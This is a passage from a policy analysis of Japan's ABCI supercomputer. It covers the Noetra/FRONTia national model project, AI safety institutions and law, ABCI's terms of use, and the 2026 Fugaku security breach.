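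That figure is accurate, but it depends on the number format. NVIDIA's specifications for a 40,000-chip site imply that 27,500 Rubin chips would reach about 480 exaflops at 8 bits, 39 times as fast as ABCI 3.0, and about 110 exaflops at 16 bits, 18 times as fast. Developers increasingly train in 8-bit or coarser formats, so the larger ratio may be more relevant by 2028.

Noetra's site would still be small by American standards. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, 16 times the capacity of Noetra's. Noetra would open about as far behind the largest American site as ABCI 3.0 did in 2024, and would presumably fall further behind, as ABCI 3.0 did, unless someone kept paying for new chips.

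This matters less if Japan is not trying to compete with the leading AI developers, and its officials have said fairly openly that it isn't. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) sets the initial aim of a model about as good as the open models that Japanese companies already use. Later versions are to add abilities useful for robots, factories and self-driving vehicles. Asia Times reports that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI, and quotes the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, arguing that Japan's path lies in data from places such as factories, elderly care and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

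The second AI Basic Plan also doesn't mention ABCI, although it names the successor to RIKEN's Fugaku. This is weak evidence of a demotion, since there is more reason for a plan for future spending to name a machine that the state has yet to buy. Fugaku's successor is also not a direct replacement for ABCI. In a study of the successor, MEXT (2025) contrasts it with computers specialised for AI and wants it to run simulation, data processing and AI together efficiently.

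### Whether FRONTia uses ABCI

Noetra plans to have its first model, for language and reasoning, by March 2027. Its own site opens more than a year after that, so it must train the model on someone else's computers. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* states only that Noetra will begin on AI computing infrastructure "operated by Japan-based providers". ABCI fits that description, but SoftBank is a more likely supplier because it is a core member of Noetra and has about twice ABCI's computing power. ABCI also stopped selling points in October.

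AIST's research track is more likely to use ABCI, because the institute owns the machine and its researchers were already using it for closely related work. In its fiscal 2025 report to ABCI, an AIST group said it had built open software for comparing ways to teach robots by demonstration and had published training data for them. However, FRONTia's main published documents do not appear to mention ABCI for either part of the project. If AIST runs its FRONTia research on ABCI, other users will face even more competition for nodes.

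ABCI's clearest link to FRONTia is through people. Noetra's development team includes engineers from AIST, according to Verdict, a business news site. Preferred Networks announced in *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) that engineers from its PLaMo team would also join, and that its chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, would lead model development. PLaMo began on ABCI, so this adds a little to the evidence that working on the machine prepares people for larger projects.

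### Talent, data and chips

A larger machine would not solve Japan's shortage of people who have built a large model from scratch, and FRONTia relies on some of them for two roles. GENIAC (2026) reports that the project introduced the directors of AIST's five research areas at a July workshop. Two of them, Okanohara and Yoshihisa Ijiri, also work in Noetra's development strategy office, two are professors at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, and only one is from AIST. Noetra plans to have about 100 engineers and researchers this fiscal year, and the priority is to hire and train them. ABCI has an advantage here because a hundred small teams can make mistakes on it without serious consequences, which they could not do on a machine reserved for one national model.

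Data may be harder to get than either chips or people. Noetra's project depends on data from its 44 investors' factories and other workplaces. Kato raises two problems that have little to do with computing power. Each company treats this data as confidential and would have to put it in the same place as its competitors' data. And if every investor pushes its own priorities, the model could end up "optimal for no one".

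Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at RIKEN, said in March 2026 that no Japanese model was in use worldwide. This is a fair criticism of the whole national effort, but it does not single out ABCI, since Japanese companies with other computers have not produced such a model either. The government's standard is also lower, since a model can be good enough to switch to even if nobody abroad wants it.

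Dependence on NVIDIA is a problem for ABCI and a bigger one for its successors. NVIDIA's *Japan Enhances AI Sovereignty With Advanced ABCI 3.0 Supercomputer* promotes ABCI as a gain for Japan's independence, but the company is due to supply the processors, network and basic design of Noetra's site too. The analyst firm theCUBE Research calls the result "sovereignty with an asterisk". Kato takes the milder view that Japan gives up control of the computing to keep control of its industrial data and the models.

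Asia Times quoted Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, warning that a change in foreign law could cut off a factory's AI and stop its production lines. A domestic model would protect against that, but the chips for training its later versions have yet to arrive. If the United States restricted exports before June 2028, Noetra could lose its site. Preferred Networks designs its own processors and plans a new generation in 2027. But its planned tests with Toyota concern running models in robots, so these chips are unlikely to replace NVIDIA's for training. Until Noetra's site is built, ABCI is the largest AI machine that METI has paid for and put into service.

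## How ABCI relates to Japan's AI safety institute, the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Promotion Act

The owner of a supercomputer can decide who trains models on it and under what conditions, so ABCI could give the Japanese state some control over how developers make AI safe. The state has barely used that control. Japan's main AI safety arrangements are a voluntary international code, a small testing institute and a framework law without penalties, and none of them appears to give ABCI a formal role. ABCI's users must follow terms about export control and misuse, but these have little to do with how a finished model behaves.

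### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7 and hosted its summit in Hiroshima. That October, the G7 published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a code of conduct that turns the principles into practical steps. Under the code, developers should test their models for serious risks, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and help users recognise AI-generated content. They should also protect a model's weights, the trained parameters, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The code is voluntary and has no penalties for developers who ignore it.

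Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Developers fill in a questionnaire about matters such as risk testing, security and internal governance, and the OECD publishes the answers but does not audit the companies. Thirteen companies had pledged to take part when the framework opened. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank).

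The only documented link between ABCI and the code is that some companies have taken part in both. Preferred Networks has the clearest connection to ABCI, where it trained PLaMo-13B. KDDI has an indirect one through ELYZA, which won a place in ABCI's 2024 round and joined the KDDI group the same year. But these reports cover a company's practices wherever it trains its models. AIST Solutions' terms of use for ABCI don't mention the code, and there is no sign that METI or AIST has asked users to follow it.

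All thirteen were companies, although public institutes such as NICT and NII have done much of the model building on ABCI. These institutes have released models for anyone to download and cannot take them back, so they arguably have more reason to publish their safety tests than a company that offers its model only through a paid service.

The government mainly treats the Hiroshima process as diplomacy. In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office says it wants to work more closely with South-East Asia and the Global South through the Friends Group, the countries beyond the G7 that support the process. It also wants to hold an AI summit in Japan "at an early date".

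### The AI Safety Institute

The government set up Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI, which also funds ABCI. AISI began with only a few dozen staff. It cannot license a model or block its release.

Much of the early work of Japan's AI Safety Institute was guidance. In September 2024 it published one guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also tests models with foreign counterparts. In an exercise published in 2025, institutes from several countries tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including Japanese. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. A Japanese institute is well placed to find such weaknesses and doesn't need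 a huge computer to do it.

AIST is one of AISI's four partner research institutes, along with NICT, RIKEN and NII, which studies how to make models trustworthy. Three of the four have trained models on ABCI, so AISI has partners who know the machine well, but there appears to be no public record of AISI running a test on it.

AISI could probably become a customer immediately if points were on sale, since ABCI's terms admit public bodies and allow evaluation. It would need only a small part of the machine. The chips in one node have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so one node could run any of the models that Japanese teams are known to have trained on ABCI. Reserving ten nodes, or 1.3 percent of the machine, for a full year would cost about 986,000 points at the 2026 reservation price, roughly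 one and a half times the smallest reservation under the frontier programme.

ABCI cannot give AISI access to the most capable models. The leading American companies do not release the weights of these models, so outside testers need the developer's permission and must use its systems. To test these models, AISI needs skilled test designers and agreements with developers far more than it needs chips.

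In July 2026 the Cabinet decided to "fundamentally strengthen the functions of AISI". Under the second AI Basic Plan, AISI is to recruit more technical specialists, and the government will prepare environments for evaluating AI. AISI will collect information on models' cyber capabilities and assess those capabilities, and the government wants it to evaluate the most advanced models before they contribute to a national security crisis. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) adds that AISI's results should lead to changes in policy and regulation. At present AISI can only advise, so ensuring that ministries use its test results when they write rules might matter more than extra staff.

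The plan sets no headcount, budget or deadline for any of this, and it does not specify where the evaluation environments will run. METI shares responsibility for the environments with the Cabinet Office and the communications ministry, so it could offer ABCI, but that would take nodes from a machine that already sells out every year.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Act sets out principles and establishes the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and which includes every Cabinet member. Businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, while research institutions need only try to. The Act sets no fines for failing to cooperate. Other laws still apply to AI, including those on copyright, personal data and crime.

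Article 16 is the closest the AI Promotion Act comes to an enforcement power. It requires the government to study AI trends and analyse cases in which improper development or use has harmed people's rights. The government can then give guidance, advice and information to those responsible, but it cannot use the Article to make a company hand over documents or stop a training run. In practice, the Article's influence depends on companies caring about their reputation and their relations with ministries, and Japanese firms probably care more about these than foreign ones do.

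This may change. In its July plan, the Cabinet Office promises to run Article 16 investigations "in a more agile manner" and to keep reviewing the relevant rules, including the Act, as more capable models appear.

Article 12 of the AI Promotion Act is the closest legal link to ABCI. It directs the state to build large computing facilities and data sets, and to promote their shared use by research institutions and businesses. ABCI is such a facility, but the Act does not name it, and METI had been funding it for years before the law existed. Article 12 attaches no safety conditions to the computing. Article 13 covers safety and requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, such as those of the Hiroshima process. The headquarters adopted guidelines in December 2025, but nothing in the Act makes access to computing under Article 12 depend on following them.

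Article 18 requires the basic plan, which the government intends to revise every year in principle. The current plan's most explicit passage on shared computing calls for its "strategic expansion" and assigns this, along with Fugaku's successor, to the science ministry alone. The plan lists METI elsewhere, among the ministries responsible for data centres and computing in general.

None of the duties in the AI Promotion Act depend on how much computing a developer uses. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has extra duties to test the model and report serious incidents. The same threshold in Japan would hardly affect ABCI, because the whole machine, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about 47 days to reach it. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model took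 around 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. A rule meant to cover ABCI's users would need a much lower threshold, which would also cover many models that pose little danger.

### What binds ABCI's users

Japan has no AI safety law with penalties, so the strictest rules for a team using ABCI are in its contract. The November 2024 version of AIST Solutions' terms lets the company reject a project that might harm the public or national interest, and ask for more information or an outside opinion before it decides. Users may use the machine only for the purpose they declared, and may not develop viruses or other harmful programs, break the law or do anything socially unacceptable. They must report on their use if the company asks. The company can suspend a user for "management" needs without giving a reason, and may make the suspension public. According to an ABCI notice,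 a revised version of the terms took effect on 23 March 2026.

On paper, these broad powers would let AIST Solutions stop a dangerous training run, but it would have trouble recognising one. The terms allow the operators to record how many chips a job uses and what kinds of program it runs, so they can see that someone is training a large model. But staff may not look at a user's data, including the model, without permission, unless running the service or a legal order requires it. The terms also don't require safety tests before or after training. The ban on harmful programs could hinder such tests, since one way to find out whether a model can write a working virus is to have it write one.

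The terms deal with export control in much more detail. Japanese law treats giving certain technology to a foreign person as an export even if the technology never leaves the country, and access to a powerful computer can raise the same concern. ABCI's *Agreements & Terms of Use* lists a separate checklist for non-residents. A foreigner who works at an office in Japan, or has been in the country for at least six months, normally counts as a resident. But on the application form, anyone who also holds a post at an organisation abroad counts as a non-resident, even if they live in Japan. So the two FRONTia research directors who teach at Carnegie Mellon would apparently need an extra review to log in.

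ABCI announced for fiscal 2026 that export-control checks would take place every year, even for groups continuing earlier work. When service resumed in April, ABCI refused "for the time being" to let groups add non-residents or "Specified Category Persons", who are people living in Japan but under strong foreign influence, for example through a contract with a foreign government. Export control is the one area where public ownership clearly restricts who can train AI on ABCI. The checks protect Japanese technology, but they don't prevent a Japanese team that passes them from training an unsafe model.

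### The Fugaku breach

A team that trains on a shared computer will find it hard to follow the Hiroshima code's advice on protecting model weights alone, because security depends partly on the operator and every other user. In November 2026, attackers broke into RIKEN's Fugaku through a public website that showed the machine's operating status, according to Jiji Press' *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026). They had access from 10 to 13 November, and RIKEN shut the machine down the next morning. The personal details of 4,597 users of Fugaku and another RIKEN machine may have leaked, along with some of their stored research data.

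The attackers also took 430 keys that Fugaku's users had stored on it to log in to supercomputers and clouds elsewhere. 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026) reports that 233 of these had no passphrase, so anyone holding the file could use them until the other institution cancelled them. RIKEN found signs that someone had used some of the keys to connect to outside systems. It has not named those systems, and no public evidence shows that ABCI was among them. But ABCI's users also log in with such keys, and a researcher who works on both machines could easily have left one on Fugaku.

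Kyoto University turned on multi-factor authentication for its supercomputer the day news of the Fugaku intrusion broke, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. RIKEN admitted that it spends little on security compared with electricity and other running costs. Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, questioned whether RIKEN had properly separated its key internal systems from those open to the internet. He also said research institutions have to balance security against ease of use.

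AIST has had a serious security breach. Its *産総研の情報システムに対する不正なアクセスに関する報告* (2018) describes how attackers stole staff login names, guessed passwords and used one internal server to reach others, where they stole or viewed files. AIST discovered the breach in February 2018, six months before ABCI opened. The attack affected AIST's e-mail and internal systems, and is weak evidence about ABCI's security today.

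If something similar happened to ABCI, users would bear most of the loss. AIST Solutions promises reasonable protection for their data, but its terms exclude liability for damage from accidents and incidents unless the company caused them deliberately. A start-up whose unreleased model was stolen probably could not recover the model's value. AIST could improve security without a new law, and users would mostly welcome this safety measure, even if it added log-in steps.

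### Whether access to computing should depend on safety

The government believes Japan should encourage AI while managing its risks through flexible rules. In its plan, the Cabinet Office puts development and governance under separate headings and relies mainly on voluntary steps by businesses. Hiroki Habuka, a Kyoto University law professor who earlier worked on digital governance at METI, has defended a similar approach. He favours existing sector-specific laws and guidance that officials can update quickly, because detailed rules for AI soon go out of date.

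There are good practical reasons to keep safety conditions out of ABCI's contracts. The conditions would bind the university groups and small companies that need public computing, but not SoftBank, which could train larger models on its own clusters. A team that disliked the conditions could move to a commercial cloud if it had the money. The Hiroshima code is mainly about the most capable models, and ABCI's users are far from building those. METI also has much more influence over a large Japanese model through its yearly decision on whether to keep funding Noetra's project than it has through ABCI.

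Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can observe and restrict chips more easily than data or algorithms, and can direct computing towards beneficial projects. But they warned against controlling small-scale computing, a warning that weakens the case for strict conditions at ABCI.

Their argument about directing computing fits ABCI better. Britain applied it in 2023, when the government set up its own AI safety institute and promised it priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Japan could do the same for AISI, which would need only a handful of ABCI's nodes to test most open models and retest them when new versions came out. Priority access would also spare AISI from competing for points each spring with the teams whose models it might want to test.

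Conditions on large runs are harder to justify, though mild ones seem reasonable. AIST could ask any team that reserves 32 or more nodes to publish its safety tests or answer the OECD's questionnaire. This would take some staff time but would not stop anyone from training, and it would include the public institutes that were missing from the first list of companies. It would not make Japan's most powerful models much safer, because developers will probably train those elsewhere.
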